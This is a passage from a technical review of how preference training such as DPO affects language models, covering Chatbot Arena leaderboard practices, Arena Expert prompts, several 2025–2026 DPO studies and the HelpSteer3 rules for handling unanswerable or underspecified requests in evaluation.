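Developers can also fit a model to Chatbot Arena without training on its prompts, by entering several unreleased versions and releasing the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta before the launch of Llama 4. To show that chance affects scores, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied that this gap was within the margin of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and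 said the advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

New votes correct for luck, but they come from the same kind of users, so they cannot show whether a version does well only with those users. An evaluator would need prompts from another source to find out.

Arena has since changed several of its rules. Under one LMArena policy, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the model's score was marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, if a company first tested a model anonymously, the site has marked its score as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April version of the policy, also commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models.

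Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, for example to three. The April policy lets companies test multiple versions, with no fixed limit, and withdraw an unreleased model. Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms, so developers can still learn from the people who will judge their models.

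### Whether expert prompts make a better test

Arena Expert, which LMArena introduced in November 2025, ranks models on the site's most demanding prompts. LMArena uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify each prompt by whether it shows the knowledge and reasoning of a specialist. About 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for Arena's older "hard" category, which uses the seven criteria from Arena-Hard. Most expert prompts are also in the hard category, and the rest tend to be advanced questions on nontechnical subjects.

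Models' scores differ more on the expert prompts. LMArena compared the range of scores among the top 30 models in each category, using equal numbers of votes so that a small sample would not exaggerate the differences. The last column below shows each range as the chance that the top model beats the one in 30th place.

| Prompts | Range of scores | Top model's chance of beating the 30th |
|---|---|---|
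| All | 56 | 58% |
| Hard | 66 | 59% |
| Expert | 84 | 62% |

The increase from 58% to 62% is modest, and the scores are much less certain because there are so few expert prompts. The top model on the expert leaderboard scored 1,501 with a margin of 26 points, and the next scored 1,484 with a margin of 17, so the order of the two was unclear despite the wider range.

A wider range of scores does not by itself make a test better. A set of prompts in Welsh might separate models even more sharply, but it would be a poor measure of how well they serve most users. Expert prompts seem to measure a somewhat different ability from the full set. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 scored much higher on expert prompts than on all prompts, while GPT-4o scored much lower. A more sensitive measure of the same ability would have widened the gaps between models but left their order roughly the same.

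Part of the reason may be the mix of subjects. Mathematics is the second most common category among expert prompts, while writing and language is second among all prompts. The expert ranking therefore gives more weight to mathematical skill, whether or not difficulty has any effect. An evaluator could separate the effects of subject and difficulty by comparing expert and ordinary prompts within one subject. LMArena has controlled the mix by reweighting votes so that its eight largest occupational categories count equally, but it did this for all prompts, not for expert prompts alone.

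Some evidence suggests that the expert ranking reflects useful ability. LMArena compared it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that relies on human experts. Among the models they had in common, both ranked Claude Opus 4.1 first, Grok 4 second to last, and GPT-4o last. In contrast, LMArena's ranking with equal weight for each occupation put a version of GPT-4o well above Grok 4. Expert prompts may therefore predict performance on professional work better than ordinary prompts do, but the comparison includes too few models to establish this.

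The biggest uncertainty is who casts the votes. DeepSeek-V3 judges only the prompt, and someone who is not an expert may write a prompt that sounds expert. One of LMArena's examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. Either an economist or a student could have written it. The student would have more trouble noticing a flaw in the proof, much as the judges in Wen and colleagues' study approved many wrong answers to hard questions. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found good agreement between the site's voters and expert raters, but that was before the expert category existed. Specialists could check a sample of the votes on expert prompts to see whether that agreement holds on the most difficult ones.

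Expert prompts work best for measuring preference training when they form a separate stratum, weighted to match their share of the target population, even if this weighting makes the differences between models look smaller.

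## DPO: where gains carry over and where they do not

The experiment with Arena data left open how far gains from preference training carry over to other prompts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 give better evidence because they test the same model before and after DPO or a variant of it.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, on one kind of text and tested them on another. In the main task, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts and then summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In a second task, they learned from answers on AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and then answered cooking questions from AskCulinary.

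GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with one written by a person. The win rates exclude ties, so 50% means that the tested model did as well as the human writers.

When both of Llama's training stages used Reddit posts, nearly three-quarters of DPO's gain on Reddit posts carried over to news articles. The SFT model won 59.6% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 36.1% on news articles. DPO raised these win rates to 89.9% and 58.1%, gains of 30.3 and 22.0 points. Karouzos and colleagues concluded from the DPO model's 31.8-point gap between Reddit posts and news articles that DPO transfers poorly, but the SFT model already had a gap of 23.5 points.

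A small gap between the Reddit and news win rates can also result from poor performance on Reddit posts. The researchers trained Llama on the same preferences with PPO and with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method. On news articles, the three methods had similar win rates of 58.1% for DPO, 58.8% for GRPO and 59.7% for PPO. PPO did better on news than on Reddit posts only because its win rate there had dropped to 44.3%, well below the SFT model's. Someone choosing a model to summarize news should compare the news win rates and ignore the gap.

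### Preparing a model for the new domain

Karouzos and colleagues tried several ways to improve the results on news. Some models saw human-written news summaries during SFT, before DPO on Reddit preferences. For others, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote new summaries of the news articles. The DPO pairs then used the larger model's summary as the preferred answer and the human one as the rejected answer, a technique called pseudo-labeling. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the effect of DPO measured from the SFT model in the same row:

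| SFT data | DPO pairs | Effect of DPO on Reddit posts | Effect of DPO on news | Final win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | +30.3 | +22.0 | 58.1% |
| Reddit and news, mixed | Reddit | +26.2 | +11.2 | 68.5% |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit | +24.7 | +9.2 | 65.6% |
| News | Reddit | +1.6 | +1.9 | 56.8% |
| Larger model's news summaries | Larger model over human | +0.1 | −4.9 | 78.5% |

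Mixing news into the SFT data raised the final win rate on news by about ten points, even though DPO then added less. Pseudo-labeling gave the highest win rate, but the gain came from SFT on the larger model's summaries, which had already reached 83.4% before DPO lowered the score.

The test also favored pseudo-labeling. Its DPO pairs trained the model to prefer the larger model's summaries to human ones, and the judge then compared the trained model's summaries with human ones. Comparing them with summaries from another source would show how much of the advantage remains.

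Olmo 3's results were very different. When SFT and DPO both used Reddit data, DPO lowered its win rate by 2.4 points on Reddit posts and raised it by 2.7 on news. After SFT on the mixed data, DPO on the same Reddit preferences raised the win rate by 46.3 points on Reddit posts and 26.5 on news. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would show whether the models really differ this much or the training is unstable.

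In the forum task, DPO on the engineering answers produced hardly any gain that could carry over. Llama's win rate stayed the same on engineering questions and rose 1.4 points on cooking questions, while Olmo's fell 1.1 points on engineering and 6.8 on cooking. The paper nevertheless reports that helpfulness carries over well, because the win rates on engineering and cooking questions were similar.

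The judge's scores may also not reflect some effects of the change in subject. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavor. The DPO model explained at length how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, as an engineer might. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the judge rewards clear, confident explanations and gives less weight to whether an answer suits a cooking forum.

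### The cost in diversity

To measure diversity, the researchers had each Llama model write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. They compared the meanings of the summaries and subtracted the average similarity from 1, so a score near 0 means the summaries are nearly identical in meaning. With Reddit data in both stages, the DPO model scored 0.23, lower than the SFT model. PPO and GRPO preserved somewhat more diversity than DPO.

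After pseudo-labeling, the score fell to 0.06 or 0.07 for DPO and similar methods. The variety of wording also fell, from about 0.86 to 0.51 on a separate scale. For summaries, some of this may be an improvement, since the outputs also contradicted one another less often. But it would be a loss for someone who asks for another advertising slogan and gets nearly the same one.

A win rate based on one answer per prompt cannot detect this loss of variety. Most capability benchmarks cannot detect it either, because they reward a correct answer even if the model would give the same one every time. An evaluator who cares about brainstorming or fiction has to generate several answers to the same prompt and compare them.

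### AlpacaEval beside MMLU and GSM8K

Papers on DPO often report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with 805 prompts and a model judge. Most compare the tested model with GPT-4 Turbo, but some compare it with its own SFT version. A small model might therefore score 19% in one paper and 69% in another after similar training.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, used the standard version to compare eleven preference-training methods. They started from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B and trained them on the UltraFeedback preference pairs. Their own method, LSC-DPO, changes how much the model learns from each pair as training goes on. In ordinary DPO, the weight of a pair is

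weight = 1 / (1 + e^(βm))

where m measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since training began. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as m grows. LSC-DPO adjusts β during training to keep the weight near a target of about 0.4.

The table shows how many points four of the methods gained or lost compared with the SFT model. R-DPO is a version of DPO that discourages long answers, and ORPO combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

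| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | +12.4 | +0.6 | +5.8 |
| Llama 3, LSC-DPO | +15.9 | +0.5 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3, R-DPO | +12.7 | −0.1 | −9.6 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | −0.4 | +0.3 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3, DPO | +8.7 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3, LSC-DPO | +13.6 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3, R-DPO | +10.8 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3, ORPO | +0.9 | −0.2 | −14.7 |

The AlpacaEval gains look modest because GPT-4 Turbo is a strong opponent. DPO raised Llama's win rate against it from 6.8% to 19.2%. Under the formula that reward models use, the DPO model would win about 77% of comparisons with its own SFT version.

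None of the eleven methods changed either model's MMLU score by as much as one point. GSM8K scores varied far more, with changes from −14.7 to +5.8 points. AlpacaEval gains predicted these changes poorly. DPO and R-DPO improved Llama's AlpacaEval score about equally but moved its GSM8K score in opposite directions. R-DPO favors short answers, which may have led Llama to skip steps in its reasoning, but Qwen3 did not lose points on GSM8K under the same method.

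GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two scores on it has a margin of error of roughly three to four points. Llama's 5.8-point gain is probably real, while Qwen3's 2.3-point gain could be due to chance.

### How the settings and the judge change the result

The measured effect of DPO also depends on β, which controls how close the model stays to its SFT version. Qu and colleagues' main results use β = 0.01. When they raised β, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 19.2% to 8.7% at β = 0.10 and 6.6% at β = 0.80, just below the SFT model's 6.8%. If an evaluator had tested only β = 0.80, the preference data would have seemed useless. Likewise, when a paper reports no loss on benchmarks, the reason may be that training barely changed the model.

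More surprisingly, when Qu and colleagues considered adding Arena-Hard to their tests, they found that eight preference-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, released by other researchers, all scored below the SFT model. On the original prompts, the SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. On a newer, harder set, they scored 9.2% and 2.3%. The judge was GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 model that earlier papers used.

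Preference training had improved the same models' scores on AlpacaEval. The different result on Arena-Hard could come from its different prompts or from the newer judge, GPT-4.1. Having GPT-4.1 judge the AlpacaEval answers would separate the two explanations. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because the new scores might not be comparable with the old ones. That concern is reasonable, but the scores are still evidence that preference training can help on one chat test and hurt on another.

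### Choosing when to stop training

The results of a training run can also depend on when it ends. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) tested models repeatedly over five passes through the preference data. They compared DPO with their method, MMPO, which raises the combined probability of both answers, with more weight on the preferred one, and adds a term similar to DPO's. They reported average accuracy on ten benchmarks, including MMLU but not GSM8K, and AlpacaEval win rates against each model's SFT version.

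For Llama 3 8B, the DPO version with the highest win rate won 64.5% of comparisons and averaged 57.4 on the benchmarks. Another version won 64.0% and averaged 59.2, so its win rate was half a point lower but its benchmark average was almost two points higher. The tradeoff was larger for a model with 360 million parameters. Its DPO version with the highest win rate won 71.8% and averaged 35.0, while the one with the highest benchmark average won 57.1% and averaged 36.6.

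Najafi and Fyshe chose their training settings by preference accuracy, which is how often a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one in pairs it did not train on. This measure can be misleading. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a model as DPO moved it further from its starting point. Its preference accuracy kept rising, but its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell.

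DPO learns from answers in a fixed dataset, whereas a win rate measures the answers the model writes itself. As training changes the model, its own answers can become less like those in the dataset. The model can therefore get better at ranking the dataset's answers while its own get worse. This may be part of the reason that, in one of Najafi and Fyshe's runs, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against its SFT version fell from 44.7% to 11.8%.

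### When the training prompts cover the skill

Preference training can raise benchmark scores substantially if the training data covers the right skills. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public preference datasets by running DPO with the same settings on each. One contained only coding problems, while another, TuluDPO, mixed factual questions, mathematics, code and other requests. The researchers also built a mixture, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from all five.

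They tested SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 14 benchmarks. Each cell shows the change from the SFT model in points, first for Llama and then for Qwen:

| Benchmark | Code pairs | TuluDPO | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | +12.8, +11.9 | +9.3, +7.8 | +11.1, +9.6 |
| GSM8K | +0.2, +1.0 | +3.3, +5.6 | +6.3, +11.4 |
| IFEval | −2.6, +3.0 | +7.9, +10.0 | +8.7, +11.8 |
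| MMLU | −2.3, +0.4 | +1.2, +0.7 | +2.3, +1.6 |
| Average of all 14 | +0.1, +1.6 | +3.9, +3.0 | +6.0, +5.5 |

The code pairs produced the largest gains on HumanEval but barely changed GSM8K scores. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a single gain of this size would be weak evidence, but both models improved, and both also gained at least seven points on HumanEval+, which tests the programs more strictly. The broad mixtures raised scores on a wider range of skills, and UltraMix had the best average on all eight models tested.

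This pattern helps explain Qu and colleagues' results, because UltraFeedback contains some reasoning and mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues also trained their two models on UltraFeedback, and GSM8K scores rose by 2.3 and 3.7 points while MMLU scores rose by less than one point. DPO on this dataset raised GSM8K scores more than MMLU scores in all four models across the two papers.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts' subject, because the datasets also differ in size and quality. A separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of the pairs in the general datasets, but in a smaller share of the code pairs. A cleaner experiment would use the same number of equally reliable pairs and change only their subject.

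UltraMix has another advantage on these benchmarks because they guided the choice of its training data. Its first version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and IFEval, so the researchers added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 factual and reasoning pairs. Scores on those tests improved, as did most others. This is a sensible way to develop a dataset, but testing UltraMix on benchmarks that played no part in its design would give a fairer estimate of its general value.

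### When the rejected answers are correct

Preference pairs that cover a skill can still fail to improve it if they reward the wrong behavior. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained Llama 3 8B on text about 265 articles and stories, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about them without showing it the text. It answered 56.2% correctly. They then ran DPO on about 52,600 pairs of answers to new questions about the same articles, with a reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

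Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy even though the pairs covered exactly the right material. With the settings from the original DPO paper, the best version scored 52.8%, and accuracy had fallen to 47.0% by the end of training. This happened because the model already knew many of the answers. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones mainly in length and wording, so DPO made many correct answers less likely.

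Yamamoto and Kawahara used GPT-5 mini to find these pairs and reversed the preference in them. They also reduced the weight of the reversed pairs so that differences in style would cancel out across the dataset. For example, suppose that two pairs have a wrong rejected answer and three have a correct one. If each reversed pair has a weight of 2/3, the total push toward the preferred style is

2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0

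The pairs with a real factual difference still teach the model to avoid errors. With this change, the best version scored 59.2%, and the average over three runs was 58.6%, 2.3 points above the starting model. The difference was larger on questions about facts that change over time, such as a football player's team, where accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after the modified version.

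### How a test protocol can create a false gain

A benchmark score can also change because the test suits one version of a model better than another. Chat models learn from text in a fixed layout called a chat template, with special markers that show where the user's message begins and where the model should reply. If an evaluator leaves out the template, the model receives the question in a form that was rare in its fine-tuning data.

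Yamamoto and Kawahara report that, without its chat template, an instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 0.290 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 0.25. After further training on plain text, it scored 0.528.

Taken at face value, these scores would imply an enormous gain in knowledge. If a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, then

score = share known + 0.25 × (1 − share known)

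By this calculation, the model had learned about 5% of the answers before the extra training and 37% after it. But Yamamoto and Kawahara used Gemma in their experiment on changing facts, where the training text was mostly about facts such as who played for which team in which years. That text could hardly have taught the model the law, medicine and physics that MMLU tests.

Much more likely, the model could already answer many of the questions, but only with the chat template, and the extra training on plain text restored its ability to answer without it. More than half of that text consisted of questions and answers, which probably helped too. Testing the model with the chat template before and after the extra training would check this explanation. If the training added knowledge, the score should rise there as well.

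The same mistake could distort a measurement of preference training. Suppose an SFT model and its DPO version know the same amount, but DPO makes the model more dependent on the chat template. A test without the template would make the DPO model appear to have lost knowledge, a loss that users would never notice. If DPO made the model less dependent on the template, the same test would show a false gain.

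Rules for handling unreadable answers can have a similar effect. In some of the ordinary DPO runs on the article questions, the share of readable answers fell to between 59% and 84%. Yamamoto and Kawahara generated eight answers per question and scored one chosen at random from those the program could read. This keeps many format errors from counting as wrong answers, but it also hides how often a user would get a badly formatted reply. Reporting the share of readable answers separately from accuracy would show this.

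### Predicting which benchmarks will move

The best predictor of a gain in these studies is whether the preferred answers show the tested skill better than the rejected ones. Pairs of good and bad programs should raise coding scores, and a broad mixture with reliable mathematics pairs should raise GSM8K scores. If the two answers are equally correct and differ only in presentation, a chat win rate is more likely to rise than a benchmark score. The evaluator can check this before training by reading a sample of the pairs and counting how often the rejected answer is wrong.

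The effect of DPO on a benchmark score also depends on the kind of answer the benchmark requires. MMLU is multiple choice and depends heavily on facts from pretraining, so a reasonable guess is that ordinary DPO changes a small model's score by less than a point. GSM8K scores can change more in either direction, because the model has to write out a solution and preference training changes how it writes. A low β or a long training run makes larger changes more likely, including harmful ones.

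Side effects on other skills are much harder to predict. After DPO on the code pairs, none of Qwen's scores on the 12 benchmarks outside coding changed by more than three points. With the same pairs and settings, Llama lost 9.9 points on a science exam, 7.0 on HellaSwag and 6.5 on another commonsense test, and gained 9.3 on TruthfulQA. An evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the training prompts. A forecast based on the data can help an evaluator choose which benchmarks to watch, but the evaluator still has to test each model on skills its training did not cover.

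## HelpSteer3: requests that a model cannot meaningfully answer

Some prompts in a chat log are unanswerable requests, which the tested model cannot carry out as written because it lacks a tool, a file, current information or a detail that only the user knows. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page when the model has no internet access, or mention an attached file that is not part of the conversation. The model can explain the problem or make something up. Either way, the judge has to choose between two replies that do not do what the user wanted.

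When NVIDIA's researchers collected preference data, they wrote detailed rules for requests that a model cannot meaningfully answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each between two answers. The general and scientific prompts came from WildChat, and the coding and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT. Seventeen models wrote the answers, and three to five people compared each pair.

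NVIDIA used the comparisons to train reward models, so these are rules for training data. An evaluator can also use them for a test set, but a prompt that adds little to a reward model's training may still reveal something about the tested models.

### What annotators had to skip

Annotators checked each task against a list of flags and skipped it if any flag applied. One flag covered tasks beyond the models' capabilities, and another covered events after July 2024, because annotation began in August. The examples below paraphrase those in the guidelines.

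| Request | Example | What the models may have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Open a link | Summarize the article at this address | Internet access |
| Read an unattached file | Summarize the attached book | The text of the book |
| Use the host computer | Show the contents of a system file | Access to the computer |
| Use today's date | What happened 20 years ago today? | The date |
| Make or analyze images, audio or video | Generate an image of the Golden Gate Bridge | Image and sound tools |
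| Change sampling settings | Write a bedtime story with temperature 10 | Control over the settings |
| Know about recent events | Who won the most gold medals at the 2024 Olympics? | Recent information |

A model can still give a useful answer to some of these requests. A model that cannot change its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, can still write the bedtime story. Annotators also skipped requests for more than 2,000 words, such as a 10,000-word essay, although a model could have offered an outline or a first part. In a test set, such prompts would show whether preference training makes a model more or less likely to do the part of a request that it can.

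The date rule still allowed some questions about events that happened after a model's knowledge ended. For example, Spain won the European football championship on July 14, 2024, just before the rule's cutoff date, so annotators rated answers to questions about it. They did not lower a model's correctness score if it explained that its knowledge ended in May 2023, before the tournament, but they did if it gave an outdated answer without such a warning.

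The remaining flags have little to do with what a model can answer. They cover personal information, unsafe content, copyrighted text, questions about the assistant itself, and medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Annotators also skipped tasks that needed coding or another language if they didn't have the right background. An evaluator who copied the whole list would exclude, for example, the question of what to do when feeling depressed, even though models can respond to it and preference training could change how warmly or cautiously they do so.

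Outside the coding part of the dataset, annotators skipped a task if either answer contained nontrivial code, even if the user had not asked for any. This part of the coding rule would be particularly risky in a test set. If preference training made a model add code examples more often, the rule would remove the prompts on which its behavior had changed.

It is unclear how many tasks the flags removed, because the HelpSteer papers' accounts of data collection give the sizes of the finished datasets but no count for each flag. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the nearest figure, for an earlier dataset of 10,681 prompts from which NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about 50% of all annotations. That figure can't be used to estimate how common unanswerable requests are, because it includes outliers and unreliable annotators' work, and the annotators did not skip requests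 that needed internet access. An evaluator has to label a sample of the chat log to estimate the share. With 300 labeled prompts, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

### When neither answer was valid

Annotators who rated a task normally marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, but they could also select "neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues reserved this option for egregious problems, where both answers deserved only 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. The option would fit two invented summaries of an article that neither model could open, but also an ordinary question that both models got badly wrong.

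A single vote for this option removed the pair from the dataset, even if the other annotators clearly preferred one response. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of choosing it for a particular pair, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. With five annotators, it is 41%. This strict rule is reasonable for training data, because a reward model learns little from a choice between two bad answers, and losing some pairs matters little in a large dataset.

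In a test set, the same rule could exaggerate the effect of preference training. Suppose the SFT model and the preference-trained model both answer 40 of 100 difficult prompts acceptably, and each wins half of those comparisons. Only the preference-trained model succeeds on another 10, and both models fail on the other 50. If the evaluator drops the 50 prompts that both models fail, the preference-trained model wins 30 of 50 comparisons, or 60%. If the evaluator counts those prompts as ties, its win rate is 55%.

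The set of dropped prompts would also depend on the models, so two developers who started with the same 100 prompts would end up with different test sets. The one with the weaker model would probably drop more. Counting double failures as ties keeps the test set the same for everyone, and so does using flags that depend only on the prompt and a fixed list of tools.

### Why a request cannot be answered

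The right way to handle an unanswerable request depends on what is missing. Some of the causes below come from the user or the model, and others from how researchers prepare a chat log. The examples are invented.

| Cause | Example | Treatment in HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Draw my company's logo | Skip |
| Missing material | Correct the attached letter, with no letter attached | Skip |
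| Missing current information | Who won yesterday's match? | Skip |
| Detail known only to the user | Which of my two job offers is better? | Rate, and accept a clarifying question |
| Text lost to anonymization | Compare two novelists whose names are now placeholders | No specific flag |
| False premise | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | Rate, and generally prefer an answer that corrects the mistake |

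Adding what is missing is sometimes better than deleting the prompt. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts that language models had written. Some asked for a summary of an article without including it, and others asked for actions in the real world. The researchers had a model check for such problems and rewrite the prompts that failed. Rewriting synthetic prompts loses little, because no user sent the originals. With a chat log, the evaluator could supply an article of a similar length and subject. That would keep summarization's proper share of the test set, although the article would not be one a user chose.

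Anonymization can make a request unanswerable. Publishers of chat logs often replace names and other personal details with placeholders, so the tested model lacks information that the original model had. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to study how an assistant's stored memories affect the variety of its answers. It excluded conversations with placeholders because the placeholders could hide key information about a user's preferences.

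The same filter may be too broad for a general test set. A model can write a good email to a colleague whose name is a placeholder, but it cannot compare two unnamed novelists. The evaluator could invent a name for the colleague, as with the personal details in GPT-4's test prompts, and remove only the prompt about the novelists.

Replacing old answers can cause similar damage in longer conversations. NVIDIA did not want ChatGPT's text in its data, so the team kept the users' messages and had other models write new replies between them. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the companion dataset that supplied the prompts and answers, describes the same procedure. If a user wrote "make the third suggestion shorter" and the new reply contains only two suggestions, the request no longer makes sense. The researchers inspected about a hundred of these conversations and found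 few unnatural ones. They also thought that a few odd conversations could help train models to handle ambiguity and users' mistakes. In a test set, however, such a conversation would measure how a model handles a problem that the new replies created and no user had.

False premises differ from the other causes because the model has what it needs to respond. For example, a model that knows Einstein received the Nobel Prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect can correct a user who assumes otherwise and answer the underlying question. An evaluator should therefore keep such prompts, since removing them would hide whether preference training makes a model agree with whatever the user assumes.

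### Underspecified requests

Many requests leave out details but still allow a useful reply. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026), GPT-4o labeled more than 75% of 500 questions from WildChat as underspecified, defined in its instructions as lacking the detail needed for a concrete answer.

An underspecified question can still be answerable. The paper's examples of underspecified questions include why people lie and which continent is the most diverse. A model can give several reasons for lying, or explain that the answer about continents depends on whether the user means languages, wildlife or something else. GPT-4o found more than one valid answer for 377 of the 500 questions, or about three-quarters. It had to choose between one, several and infinitely many valid answers, with no option for none, so the study could not have counted unanswerable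 questions.

The 75% also covers only part of WildChat. Kirsten and colleagues sampled English questions to GPT-4 models, and only those that were 15 to 100 characters long and ended with a question mark. Questions this short probably leave out more information than a long prompt with a document pasted into it does. The researchers did not report checking GPT-4o's labels for the WildChat questions against human labels, so their accuracy is uncertain.

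In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their queries. For two weeks, three junior researchers used DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. When they reworded a query after seeing an answer, the study compared the first and final versions. The final version added information in 176 of 203 pairs. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits such as a time period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

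The sample shows that users can often supply such details once they have seen an attempt, so a first answer can be useful even if it rests on a guess about what the user wants. The sample can't be used to estimate how often people leave these details out, because it contains only reworded queries.

In an experiment, the same team removed this kind of information from benchmark queries. The agents' answers met the original need less well, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before. An evaluator who checked only whether the evidence supported each claim would therefore have missed the decline. The agents also struggled to recognize that something was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking.

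Asking the user for clarification is most helpful when the possible meanings call for very different answers and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For example, a model needs more details when someone asks which of two job offers to take without describing either, but someone who asks why people lie would probably find a clarifying question annoying. A judge who always rewarded clarifying questions would favor a model that asked them far too often, especially if three-quarters of short questions are underspecified.

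### How models and judges handle missing details

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case by removing the main subject from 142 factual questions. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led as chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions of each question.

| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
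|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models guessed on about two-thirds of the incomplete questions. Only 27 of these 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The models still gave the expected answer on almost a third of the prompts, partly because some shortened questions contained strong clues. A high score on such questions would partly reflect successful guessing. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking questions, so they might ask more often in an ordinary chat.

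Scoring errors nearly hid the models' best behavior, which was asking for clarification. The two raters had marked many of these requests as wrong answers, although the study's rules classified them as abstentions. An audit changed 247 labels, 238 of them for incomplete questions. Comparing the raters' labels did not reveal the problem, because both had given the same incorrect label to all 19 clarification requests or refusals in the sample they both scored. Sadi and colleagues recommend counting clarification as a separate outcome, which would also help in a preference test.

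Comparing single answers can put a clarifying question at a disadvantage, because the judge never sees the better answer that might follow. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators could assume that the conversation would continue, and the guidelines noted that a clarifying question was sometimes the best reply. An evaluator could also supply the missing detail in a second message and have judges compare the complete conversations. Judges could then credit a model for the answer its question led to, and still penalize it if the question caused an unnecessary delay.

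### The effect on a win rate

Unanswerable requests can make the measured effect of preference training too small or too large. Suppose that 20% of the prompts in a test set are unanswerable and that the trained model wins 65% of comparisons on the rest. If w is its win rate on the unanswerable prompts, in percent, the overall win rate is

0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × w

The result depends on how the judges treat the two models' replies. All the numbers in this table are invented.

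| Judges' behavior on unanswerable prompts | w | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| They choose at random | 50% | 62% |
| They reward the trained model for admitting its limits | 90% | 70% |
| They prefer the other model's bluff | 20% | 56% |

Random choices pull the result toward 50%, which shrinks the effect from 15 points to 12. Ties would change the average in the same way. The other two rows show bias, because the judges consistently favor one kind of reply. Both rows could come from the same answers, in which the trained model admits its limits and the other model bluffs. The judges' preference alone would then account for the 14-point difference between 70% and 56%.

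Either attitude is plausible. Chatbot Arena voters tended to dislike refusals in Movva and colleagues' analysis, but some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, so voters may mind less when a model honestly explains why it cannot answer. The *HelpSteer2* guidelines instead required annotators to rate a response that declined for lack of internet access above one that made up facts.

A model judge without internet access cannot tell whether a fluent summary matches the linked article. NVIDIA's human annotators could look up public web pages, which would have exposed many invented summaries. An evaluator who keeps such prompts should tell the judge which tools and information the tested models had. Otherwise, the judge might reward an invented summary or penalize a model for honestly reporting that it could not open the page.

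### Whether to remove these requests

Removing unanswerable requests can make a real improvement easier to detect. In the example with random choices, suppose 400 of the 500 test prompts are answerable. The effect is 12 points on the full set, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and 15 points on the answerable prompts alone, with a margin of about 4.7. Although the second test is smaller, its effect is larger relative to the uncertainty. To get an equally clear result without removing the unanswerable requests, the evaluator would need about 650 prompts with the same mix.

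Removal also makes sense if the research question is narrow. A developer who wants to know whether DPO has improved a model's summaries learns little from requests with no text to summarize. After removing them, the developer should state that the result applies only to requests the model could carry out.

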